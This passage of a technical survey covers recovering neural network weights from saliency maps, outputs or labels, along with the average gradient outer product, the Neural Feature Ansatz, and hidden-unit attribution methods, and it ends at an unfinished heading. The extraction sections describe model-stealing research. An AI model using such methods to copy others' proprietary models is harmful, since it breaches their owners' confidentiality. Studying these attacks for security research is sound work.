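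The jumps also give the later unit's weights. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be its weights from $u_1$ and $u_2$, each multiplied by that later unit's output weight. Across the sloping piece, the gradient changes from (1, 1) to (2, 2). Only $u_1$ is active there, so $c_1(1,1)=(1,1)$ and $c_1=1$. Across the vertical piece, the gradient changes from (2, 0) to (4, 0), so $c_1(1,1)+c_2(1,-1)=(2,0)$ and $c_2=1$. This calculation needs the first-layer weights, so recovery starts at the first layer and works upwards.

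K has four hidden units but only three visible boundaries, because the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2)$ passes F along unchanged and never produces a jump of its own. The jumps therefore give only a minimum number of hidden units.

### Copies trained on saliency maps

Milli and colleagues did not run the exact algorithm on their trained image classifiers. They trained a second network $\hat f$ to match the original's outputs and gradients, by minimising

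$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\hat f(x)\|^2+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy between the outputs and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For comparison they trained other copies on outputs alone. The query images came from a set of 10,000 that the original network had not trained on, and another 10,000 images measured the copy's accuracy. The datasets were MNIST and CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

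| Original network | Dataset | Reduction in queries with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | MNIST | About 1,000-fold (1 instead of 784) |
| Two layers | MNIST | 100-fold |
| Convolutional | MNIST | 100-fold (10 instead of 1,000, for 95% accuracy) |
| Convolutional | CIFAR10 | At least 100-fold (100 instead of 10,000) |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | CIFAR10 | 10-fold (for 75% accuracy) |

Much of this saving probably occurs because a gradient query returns more numbers than an output query. An MNIST gradient has 784 numbers for each class score, while an output has at most ten scores. The saving was much smaller for VGG11 and ResNet-18, the two networks closest to those in practical use. One possible reason is that the gradient of a deep network changes quickly from one input to the next, so a map at one image gives little information about the gradient elsewhere.

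SmoothGrad maps worked nearly as well as raw gradients for copying a network, even though Milli and colleagues chose the noise settings that produced the best-looking maps. Random noise images also worked as inputs on MNIST, where ten gradients at such inputs produced a copy of the convolutional network with 84% accuracy, compared with 71% from 10,000 outputs. On CIFAR10, ten gradients produced a copy with 50% accuracy, well below the original's.

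In other runs, the copy had a different architecture from the original, and gradients helped more when the copy was the more complex of the two. They reduced the number of queries needed 100-fold when a two-layer network copied a one-layer network, but at first only tenfold when a one-layer network copied a two-layer network. With gradients, a VGG11 copy of ResNet-18 needed a tenth as many queries, while a ResNet-18 copy of VGG11 hardly benefited.

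At best, the copies in these runs reproduce the original network's outputs without its weights. A VGG11 network cannot contain the weights of a ResNet-18, since its layers have different shapes and connections. Milli and colleagues measured accuracy on test images and did not compare weights. Even when the architectures match, two networks with 95% accuracy can have different weights and make their errors on different images.

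Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, measured agreement and parameter recovery separately. Their method recovers the directions of weight vectors and then trains the rest of the network on the original's predicted labels. On two small synthetic networks, the copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 new inputs. When the step that finds the units' signs had no access to the true weights, it got more signs wrong, but agreement stayed high. A copy can therefore match the original's predictions almost perfectly even when some of its hidden units are active on the wrong side of their boundaries.

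### Processed maps, LIME and SHAP

The exact method subtracts one gradient from another, so it is sensitive to how software processes the maps. For example, taking absolute values turns F's three gradients along $x_1=2$ into (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the jumps between them become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These jumps differ only in sign, so the method would find the second unit twice and miss the first.

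The boundaries are still in the right places, at (2, −2) and (2, 2). Without biases, every boundary passes through the origin, so these two points determine the lines $x_1+x_2=0$ and $x_1=x_2$. The lines give the directions of both weight vectors. With $d$ inputs, determining each boundary would take $d-1$ such points. Recovery can therefore still be possible after processing, but it can take much more work.

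Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies that used explanations to copy models or to expose private data. Thirteen concern copying, but six of those use counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs that receive a different prediction and so are not saliency maps. The evidence on saliency maps is mixed:

- Raw gradients again saved many queries. In a method called MEGEX, which uses no real images, a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for a similar method that used outputs alone.
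- SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped MEGEX on Fashion-MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, but were less effective on CIFAR-10.
- Yan and colleagues trained copies on predictions alone and on predictions with explanations. The explanations added 1.25 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, but 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100.
- LIME and SHAP scores for single pixels were not informative enough to help copy an image classifier.

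Oksuz and colleagues point out that many of these studies also changed the training method or the choice of inputs when they added explanations. Measuring what the explanation contributes requires running the same procedure with and without it. Query counts can also understate how many times the model was evaluated, because a single LIME or SHAP map may summarise many evaluations.

Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a controlled test in *CUTPURSE*. They started from AUTOLYCUS, a method Oksuz helped develop, which uses LIME or SHAP to choose which features of an input to alter in the next query. They made that choice random and kept everything else the same. The test covered six tabular datasets and five kinds of model, including logistic regression and decision trees.

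On average, the rankings did not help. Copies made with SHAP rankings agreed with the original 0.16 percentage points less often than copies made with random choices (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35), and those made with LIME rankings agreed 0.64 points less often (−2.53 to +1.18). The effect varied widely between cases. SHAP rankings raised agreement by 9.8 points for a decision tree trained on a mushroom dataset, but lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression on the same data.

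For tabular data, LIME divides each numerical feature into ranges and returns the edges of the range that contains the input. Using these edges to choose new feature values did improve agreement, by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points in one case. But by default the edges are quartiles of LIME's background data, so they contain information about the data, not the model. Magara and colleagues obtained almost the same gains with quartiles computed from a separate sample. LIME's edges were consistently better only when that sample lacked most of the classes.

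This is good evidence against treating any gain from an explanation as information about the model's parameters. But it covers only one use of the rankings and no neural networks. SHAP's scores can contain much more information than their ranking. For a linear model, if SHAP fills in missing features with their averages $\mu_i$, the score of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. Dividing the change in each score between two inputs by the change in its feature gives $w_i$, so two maps determine all the weights if their inputs differ in every feature.

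### Recovery from outputs alone

Milli and colleagues show that their algorithm can also recover weights without saliency maps, by estimating each gradient from small differences between the network's outputs. This takes $O(dh\log(h/\delta))$ output queries, about $d$ times as many as with gradient queries, because each estimate requires changing every input coordinate separately.

These estimates depend heavily on precise outputs. F outputs 4 at (2, 1) and 4.002 at (2.001, 1), which gives the correct slope of 2 in $x_1$. If the outputs are rounded to two decimals, both are 4.00 and the slope appears to be zero. A larger nudge would produce a change that still shows after rounding, but it might cross a boundary. For example, raising $x_2$ from 1 to 3 changes the output from 4 to 5, which suggests a slope of 0.5 in $x_2$, although that slope is zero at (2, 1). Backpropagation avoids this trade-off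 because it does not need a nudge.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, show that predicted labels alone can reveal the weights. They study the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. It is flat within a linear region and can change direction where a hidden unit switches. If a classifier chooses its first class whenever F exceeds 3, its decision boundary is the bent line from the earlier example. The line has corners at (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), and each corner lies on the boundary of one of F's hidden units.

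Labels contain less information than scores or gradients, so maps of raw scores can add information that no set of labels contains. Multiplying every class score by the same positive number, or adding the same function to all of them, leaves every label unchanged. For example, a classifier that compared 5F with 15 would give the same labels as the one above, but the gradient map of its first score would be five times as large.

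Carlini and colleagues applied their method to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters. However, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that Carlini and colleagues' step for finding the signs was a proof of concept that read the network's internal states. Ito and colleagues instead calculated the signs from data the method had already collected. They report the first complete recovery of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone, though on much smaller networks. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

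| Network | Parameters | Observed | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Kording: two hidden layers of 20 | 620 | Scores | Exponential time to find the signs |
| Crypto 2020 method: one hidden layer of 128 | About 100,000 | Scores | Exponential time to find the signs |
| Eurocrypt 2024 method: eight hidden layers of 256 | About 1.25 million | Scores | Fast for signs; an earlier method for the rest |
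| Carlini and colleagues: three hidden layers of 256 and one of 64 | 935,370 | Labels | Sign step read internal states |
| Ito and colleagues: four or six hidden layers of 16 | About 14,000 | Labels | Complete recovery from labels |

All of these are fully connected ReLU networks. Ito and colleagues also assume that the architecture is known, that any input is allowed, and that the network computes with high precision. Methods in this line of work therefore usually start with the number and width of the layers rather than recovering them.

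Depth also makes recovery harder. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some units in trained networks are active on almost every input. The number of queries needed to see such a unit switch can grow exponentially with depth. Until it switches, it acts as a linear unit, and its weights appear only in products with those of the next layer. Gradient maps have the same limitation, since they contain no jump for a unit that never switches. Ito and colleagues instead estimate the products from boundaries in the next layer. The resulting network gives the right outputs as long as the unit stays active, but its weights may differ from the original ones.

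Biswas and colleagues recovered no units in the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic ReLU network, even though they had access to gradients, hidden activations and the true weights. In a version with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, they recovered between 51 and 57 units in that layer. Their copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs.

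Many language models pose a different problem because they use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their gradients change gradually without jumps. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) use second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes, and estimate each one from four outputs. If gradients were available, the difference between two of them would give a whole row of second derivatives at once.

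Shi and Fu tested single feed-forward blocks from the language models Qwen, Llama and Gemma. With high-precision arithmetic, the recovered blocks had a median error below 1%, and for six Qwen layers it was below 0.001%. With the lower-precision number formats that models commonly use, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no recovered block matched every stored weight. They chose the inputs to each block and read its outputs directly. Nobody has worked out how to obtain a block's outputs from a complete model's final outputs. A saliency map of the complete model would not provide them directly, because it combines the derivatives of all the blocks between the input and the output.

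## What averaged gradients show about the first layer's weights

The recovery methods in the previous section rely on small differences between gradients at carefully chosen inputs. A less demanding approach averages gradients over ordinary data. The average cannot isolate individual hidden units, but in many trained networks it closely resembles a matrix computed from the first layer's weights.

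### The two matrices

Averaging gradients directly lets positive and negative entries cancel. The network $F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ has gradients (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0) in its four linear regions. If the data fall in each region equally often, the average gradient is (1, 0), as though $x_2$ had no effect. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) avoids this by multiplying each gradient by its own transpose before averaging:

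$$A=\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}\nabla S(x_p)\,\nabla S(x_p)^\top.$$

For F this gives

$$A=\frac14\left[\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each diagonal entry is the average squared gradient for one input coordinate, so the diagonal works as a saliency map for a whole dataset. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) points out that a coordinate that never affects the output has only zeros in its row and column. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small change to the input affects the output most on average. For a network with several outputs, the matrix is the sum of the matrices for each output.

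The other matrix is the Gram matrix of the first layer, $W^\top W$, where $W$ has one row of weights per hidden unit. Its diagonal gives the total squared weight on each input coordinate. For F,

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

### What the gradients prove about rank

By the chain rule, every input gradient has the form $W^\top g(x)$, where $g(x)$ contains the derivatives of the score with respect to the values $z_j$ that enter the hidden units. An input gradient is therefore always a weighted sum of the first layer's weight vectors. Substituting this into the AGOP gives an identity that Nyström (2026) uses in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*:

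$$A=W^\top Q\,W,\qquad Q=\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}g(x_p)\,g(x_p)^\top.$$

If a set of gradients contains $r$ linearly independent vectors, then $W$ has rank at least $r$ and the first layer has at least $r$ units. This holds for both trained and untrained networks. For F, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are enough to prove that $W$ has rank 2.

The bound works in one direction only, because weight vectors can cancel. Four hidden units can compute a linear function:

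$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)=2x_1.$$

The gradient with respect to the input is (2, 0) wherever it exists, so the average gradient outer product (AGOP) has rank 1, but the first layer's weight matrix has rank 2 and its Gram matrix is 4 times the identity.

Training can remove such unused directions. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) trained ReLU networks on functions of 20 inputs that vary in only five directions. They used weight decay, which penalises large weights. The first layer's weights also concentrated in about five directions, and were more concentrated when the networks had more training data.

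### The Neural Feature Ansatz

The Neural Feature Ansatz is the conjecture that training makes the Gram matrix proportional to a power of the AGOP:

$$W^\top W\propto A^{\alpha},\qquad\alpha>0.$$

Raising the AGOP to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed the ansatz in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, at first with $\alpha=1$. They also applied it to later layers, using gradients with respect to each layer's input. Computing these gradients requires white-box access.

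The ansatz cannot hold for every network, because the AGOP depends only on the function and the data, while networks with the same function can have different Gram matrices. Replacing F's first term with $\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+2x_2)$ leaves every output and gradient unchanged, but the Gram matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Any general link between the two matrices must therefore come from training.

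Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the link by computing both matrices for trained networks and correlating their entries. In the image tasks, the networks had to detect a smile, rosy cheeks, a necktie or a "5 o'clock shadow" in photographs from CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs.

| Fully connected networks | Data | Initial first-layer weights | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hidden layers of 64 | Four CelebA tasks | Standard deviation $10^{-6}$ | 0.970 to 0.998 |
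| Five hidden layers of 1,024 | 121 tabular tasks | Standard deviation $10^{-4}$ | Median above 0.85 |
| Five hidden layers of 64, with activations other than ReLU | 121 tabular tasks | The software's default | Median above 0.65 |

The CelebA figures are for the first layer, while the tabular medians cover all layers tested. On the face tasks, the correlation between the Gram matrices before and after training was below 0.001, so the match with the AGOP reflects something the network learned.

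The near-zero initial weights matter a great deal because they mean that almost everything in the final Gram matrix comes from training. Larger initial weights add a random component that the AGOP need not match. In a separate test on networks with one hidden layer, Radhakrishnan and colleagues varied the initial standard deviation from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-8}$ and found higher correlations for smaller values.

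They also subtracted the initial weights from the final ones before computing the Gram matrix. This probably changes little when the initial weights have a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$. With default initialisation, however, the median above 0.65 describes the change in the weights during training rather than the finished network's weights.

### Recovery without opening the network

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe recovering the first layer's matrix "without access to the internal structure of the neural network" as a major finding. In principle, query access is enough to compute the AGOP, though this takes 27,649 precise outputs per CelebA image. But inferring the Gram matrix from the AGOP relies on the ansatz.

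An outsider cannot check that step, because F and its rescaled version return the same result for every query. The inference is only as reliable as the outsider's knowledge of how the network was trained, including the size of its initial weights.

The correlation can also be high despite large errors. Suppose the AGOP has diagonal entries 100 and 1, the Gram matrix has diagonal entries 100 and 10, and all other entries are zero. The AGOP's second diagonal entry is wrong by a factor of ten, but the correlation is 0.996 because the largest entries dominate it. Even for F, the correlation is 0.82, although the ratio between the diagonal entries is 3 in the AGOP and 1 in the Gram matrix.

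Tansley and colleagues compared the matrices by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two matrices are proportional. For a network with five linear layers, the similarity between the Gram matrix and the appropriate power of the AGOP was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000 afterwards.

Another result in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' paper suggests that much of the information in the AGOP is about the task. They trained kernel machines, which have no hidden layers and predict from a weighted measure of similarity to the training examples. After each round of training, they computed the kernel machine's AGOP and used it to reweight the inputs for the next round. On 12 CelebA tasks, the top eigenvector of the resulting matrix had a correlation of at least 0.995 with the top eigenvector of a neural network's first-layer Gram matrix.

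Someone with the same training data could have found the first layer's dominant direction without querying the neural network, by training a different kind of model. This fits a remark in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník et al., 2024) that a trained predictor's AGOP resembles the AGOP of the function it is meant to learn. The comparison covers only the top eigenvector, so the rest of the AGOP may still be specific to the network.

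The AGOP can be useful without revealing any weights, because it shows which pixels affect the output. One network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy relied mainly on the eyes, which stood out on the diagonals of both matrices. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. The AGOP alone would have been enough to find the network's reliance on the eyes.

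### What a Gram matrix leaves open

Even an exactly known Gram matrix does not determine the first layer's weights. If $R$ is any rotation or reflection of the hidden units' space, then $R^\top R$ is the identity and

$$(RW)^\top(RW)=W^\top R^\top R\,W=W^\top W.$$

For example, a layer with units $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt2\,x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt2\,x_2)$ has the same Gram matrix as F, 2 times the identity, even though its units switch on along the axes of the plane and F's switch on along the diagonals. The Gram matrix therefore does not show what any individual unit responds to. The jumps described in the previous section do show this, because each one isolates a single unit.

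The unknown rotation accounts for only a small share of the layer's degrees of freedom. A layer with 784 inputs and 100 units has 78,400 weights, and the rotations of a 100-dimensional space have $100\times99/2=4{,}950$ degrees of freedom, so the Gram matrix fixes 73,450 independent quantities. But a rotation can change all 100 weight vectors at once, so the undetermined 6% affects the weights of every unit.

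Beaglehole and colleagues describe the same limit using the singular value decomposition, which writes $W$ as a rotation of the input space, a stretching along each axis and a rotation into the space of hidden units. The Gram matrix determines the first rotation and the stretching, but not the second rotation. It shows which combinations of pixels the layer amplifies and by how much, but not how the layer distributes them among its units.

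The Gram matrix does not determine the number of units either. Replacing F's first unit with two copies of $\mathrm{ReLU}\big((x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2\big)$, each with outgoing weight $1/\sqrt2$, gives the layer three units instead of two but leaves the function and the Gram matrix unchanged. The matrix also does not include the hidden biases or any of the weights in later layers.

### Why training can produce the relation

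The simplest proof is for a network that learns from a single example $x$, with first-layer weights $W$ that start at zero and all other weights fixed. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of $x$ to each row of $W$, so every row remains a multiple of $x$. Every input gradient is a weighted sum of those rows, so it is also a multiple of $x$. The Gram matrix and the AGOP are therefore both proportional to $xx^\top$.

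Radhakrishnan and colleagues' most general theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth and any first-layer weights. It assumes that the weights above the first layer are independent random draws, the upper layers are infinitely wide, and the inputs are normally distributed. It also averages over the output weights and makes a common simplifying assumption about independence in the backward pass.

The identity $A=W^\top QW$ shows why randomness helps. If $Q$ is a multiple of the identity, the ansatz holds with $\alpha=1$. For F,

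$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\\tfrac14&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries are a quarter because both units are active together on a quarter of the data and both raise the output. If each output weight were 1 or −1 at random, those entries would average to zero. The AGOP would be diag(1.5, 0.5) when the signs agree and diag(0.5, 1.5) when they differ, and the average of the two is the identity, which is half the Gram matrix. So the relation holds only for the average of these networks, not for any single one. Training also makes the upper layers depend on each other and on the first, so the theorem does not directly explain the correlations in trained networks.

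For deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs, Tansley and colleagues prove an exact relation. They call two adjacent layers balanced if $W_1W_1^\top=W_2^\top W_2$. With two layers, the AGOP is then

$$A=W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2W_1=W_1^\top W_1W_1^\top W_1=(W_1^\top W_1)^2,$$

so the Gram matrix is the square root of the AGOP. With $L$ layers the exponent is $1/L$. Gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps balanced layers balanced throughout training. If they start out unbalanced, weight decay makes the imbalance shrink exponentially.

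Because the exponent depends on the network's depth, someone who doesn't know the depth can recover the Gram matrix's eigenvectors from the AGOP but not its eigenvalues. For example, if the AGOP has eigenvalues 64 and 1, the Gram matrix has eigenvalues 8 and 1 in a two-layer network but 4 and 1 in a three-layer network.

*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) examines which hidden layer training produces when different hidden layers give the same function. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs without biases and learn a linear function, such as $2x_1$, from normally distributed inputs. With four or more hidden units, infinitely many arrangements of weight vectors fit such a function exactly, including the one above with diagonal weight vectors, and they all have the same AGOP.

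Tsikouras and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent from small initial weights brings every unit's weight vector close to the direction of the linear function or its opposite. In a run with 1,000 units, every weight vector was within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of one of these directions before the network had fitted the function. The Gram matrix is then nearly proportional to the AGOP, as the ansatz predicts. But a network already at one of the other exact fits would stay there, because its error is zero on every input.

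### Where the ansatz fails

F is a counterexample to the ansatz. Raising its AGOP to the power $\alpha$ gives diagonal entries $1.5^\alpha$ and $0.5^\alpha$, which are equal only when $\alpha=0$, while the Gram matrix has equal diagonal entries. Tansley and colleagues prove the failure for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which is F rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. Each function determines its two units up to order and rescaling, so a two-unit network that fits either function perfectly violates the ansatz if its incoming weight vectors have equal length.

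Whether the ansatz holds can also depend on weights that have no effect on the function. Adding a unit to F with incoming weights (2, 0) and outgoing weight 0 leaves the output unchanged, but the Gram matrix becomes diag(6, 2). This is exactly 4 times the AGOP, so the ansatz now holds.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) derive a different relation in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. Suppose training minimises the average loss $\ell$ plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of squared weights. At any point where training has settled, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

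$$\lambda W+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial z}\,x_i^\top=0.$$

Multiplying by $W^\top$ turns the derivative with respect to the units' inputs $z$ into one with respect to the network's input. For a network with one output, rearranging gives

$$W^\top W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i'\,\nabla S(x_i)\,x_i^\top,$$

where $\ell_i'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score on example $i$.

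The right-hand side contains only gradient maps, training inputs, loss derivatives and the weight-decay setting $\lambda$. Someone with all of these could calculate the Gram matrix exactly, including its scale, without seeing the weights. This doesn't conflict with the earlier point about rescaled copies, because rescaling a unit generally moves the network away from the weights where training settled.

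A network with one hidden unit, $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, shows how much precision the formula needs. Suppose it trains on the single input 1 with target 2, with half the squared error as the loss and $\lambda=0.1$. At the minimum $v=w$ and $w^2=1.9$, so the output and the gradient are both 1.9 and the loss derivative is −0.1. The formula gives $-\tfrac1{0.1}\times(-0.1)\times1.9\times1=1.9$, which equals $w^2$. With $\lambda=0.0001$ the output would be 1.9999. Rounding it to three decimals would make the error zero, and so the calculated Gram matrix would also be zero.

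In fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.0001, this relation generally matched the Gram matrices better than the ansatz did once training had converged. On CIFAR-10, however, its correlation with the Gram matrices was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, so the relation is of little use for a network whose training stopped early.

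Boix-Adsera and colleagues also construct a case where the ansatz fails almost completely. A network with squared activations learns $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, and all but about one in 100,000 of its inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient at that input is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP is concentrated on the first two coordinates. But the network needs larger weights for the term $x_3x_4$, which matters only on the rare inputs. After training, the AGOP had a cosine similarity below 0.068 with the Gram matrix, compared with 0.994 for the convergence formula. The dataset is extreme, but it shows that averaging over data can hide weights that matter on unusual inputs.

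The ansatz usually works on ordinary data, and a partial explanation is that, in a certain class of kernel machines, the AGOP and the convergence formula expand into similar sums over pairs of training examples. The sums differ only in how they weight each pair, and the two weightings were nearly proportional in a test on modular arithmetic.

### Directions without magnitudes

In more recent work, Nyström replaces the ansatz with the weaker condition that the two matrices share eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues. F meets this condition trivially, because every direction is an eigenvector of a multiple of the identity. Nyström concludes from theory and experiments that training does not always produce even shared eigenvectors, and that the agreement varies with the layer and the scale of the weights.

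Kumar (2026), *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, measured directions and magnitudes separately in networks learning functions that vary only within a known subspace of the inputs. In all 33 set-ups, the AGOP's leading eigenvectors were aligned or becoming aligned with that subspace during thousands of training steps in which the loss oscillated. But the first layer's squared weights were not necessarily concentrated in the subspace. The AGOP can therefore identify the right directions without showing how much of the layer's weight lies outside them.

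Kumar trained these networks with a version of Muon, an optimiser that gives every direction in a weight update the same size. This probably puts more weight outside the relevant subspace than ordinary gradient descent would. Kumar also notes that the finding does not by itself contradict a relation between the Gram matrix and the network's own AGOP. An exponent below 1, for example, would make the AGOP's eigenvalues more equal and so allow more weight outside the subspace.

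## Gradients taken at hidden units and weights

A saliency map rates the importance of inputs only, because it consists of derivatives with respect to the input. Before backpropagation reaches the input, it also computes the derivative of the output score with respect to every hidden activation, and training uses derivatives with respect to the weights. Anyone with white-box access can use these derivatives to estimate the importance of hidden units and weights.

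At the input (2, 1), the networks $F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $G(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ have the same input gradient, (2, 0), but their hidden units have different scores when each activation is multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it. The hidden units of $F$ have activations of 3 and 1, each with a derivative of 1, so their scores are 3 and 1, which add up to the output of 4. The single hidden unit of $G$ has an activation of 2 and a derivative of 2, so its score is 4.

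Weights work the same way. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$ is $x_i$ times the derivative at that unit, as long as the unit is active. Multiplying by the weight gives one score per connection:

| | From $x_1$ | From $x_2$ | Total for the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, first unit | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| F, second unit | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| F, both units | 4 | 0 | 4 |
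| G, only unit | 4 | 0 | 4 |

F's totals for the two inputs, (4, 0), are its gradient times input, and they equal G's. The input map is the sum of the hidden units' rows. The totals on the right equal the hidden-unit scores here because neither network has biases.

Rescaling a hidden unit does not change its score, because the activation and the derivative change by opposite factors. Other functionally identical networks have different scores. For example, the two three-unit networks that compute the same function with opposite signs have scores of (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3) at the input (1, 2). Hidden-unit scores therefore violate implementation invariance, which is unavoidable because they describe the implementation.

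### Conductance

Grad-CAM already takes its gradients at a hidden layer, but its finished map is a sum over filters and does not show how much each one contributed. Conductance, from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keeps the units separate. It splits each Integrated Gradients score by the hidden unit $y$ through which the effect passes:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

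with both derivatives taken at $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. Adding over the inputs gives the unit's total conductance, and the totals for any one layer add up to $S(x)-S(x')$.

With a baseline of (0, 0), F's units have conductances of 3 and 1 at (2, 1). With a baseline of (0, 2), the first unit's activation rises only from 2 to 3 and the second's from 0 to 1, so each has a conductance of 1. Splitting these conductances by input gives (2, −1) for the first unit and (2/3, 1/3) for the second. The two pairs add up to (8/3, −2/3), F's Integrated Gradients scores from that baseline.

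Like Integrated Gradients, conductance can still credit a hidden unit where the output has levelled off, because it counts the part of the path on which the output was rising. Activation times gradient gives the unit zero there.

Computing conductance from the definition is slow. But the sum of $(x_i-x_i')\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ over the inputs is just the rate at which $y$ changes along the path, so the total is

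$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives this equivalence, so it is enough to record each unit's activation and gradient at points along the path. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this form to score neurons in a language model that ranks documents for a search query.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they switched off the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and recorded the drop in the class score. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the drop, raw activation 0.07, and activation times gradient 0.92. They argue that removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient and so favours the last method. That is plausible, but activation times gradient still predicted the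 effect of removing a single filter better than conductance did, and it takes less computation.

Conductance was better at finding filters that matter for a whole class. The researchers trained small classifiers on a few selected filters to distinguish five ImageNet classes. With ten filters, average accuracy over four sets of classes was 82% for filters selected by conductance, 76% for activation times gradient and 49% for activation alone.

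### Attribution patching

The usual way to test a component of a language model is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary", and a second prompt in which Mary gives the bag. It measures the difference between the model's scores for the two names.

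This takes a separate run for every activation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If $a$ is a component's activation in the current run, $a'$ is the activation to be swapped in and $M$ is the output measure, the estimate is

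$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)^\top\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

Attribution patching is gradient times input with a hidden activation in place of the input and the other prompt as the baseline. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that it reduces the computation needed to score every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL by a factor of 30,000. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the method to connections between components and found that it outperformed existing ways of searching for circuits, the subnetworks responsible for a task.

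Nanda recommends the method for generating hypotheses. In his tests, its estimates were decent for small activations, such as a single attention head's output, but bad for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

### How far off the estimates are

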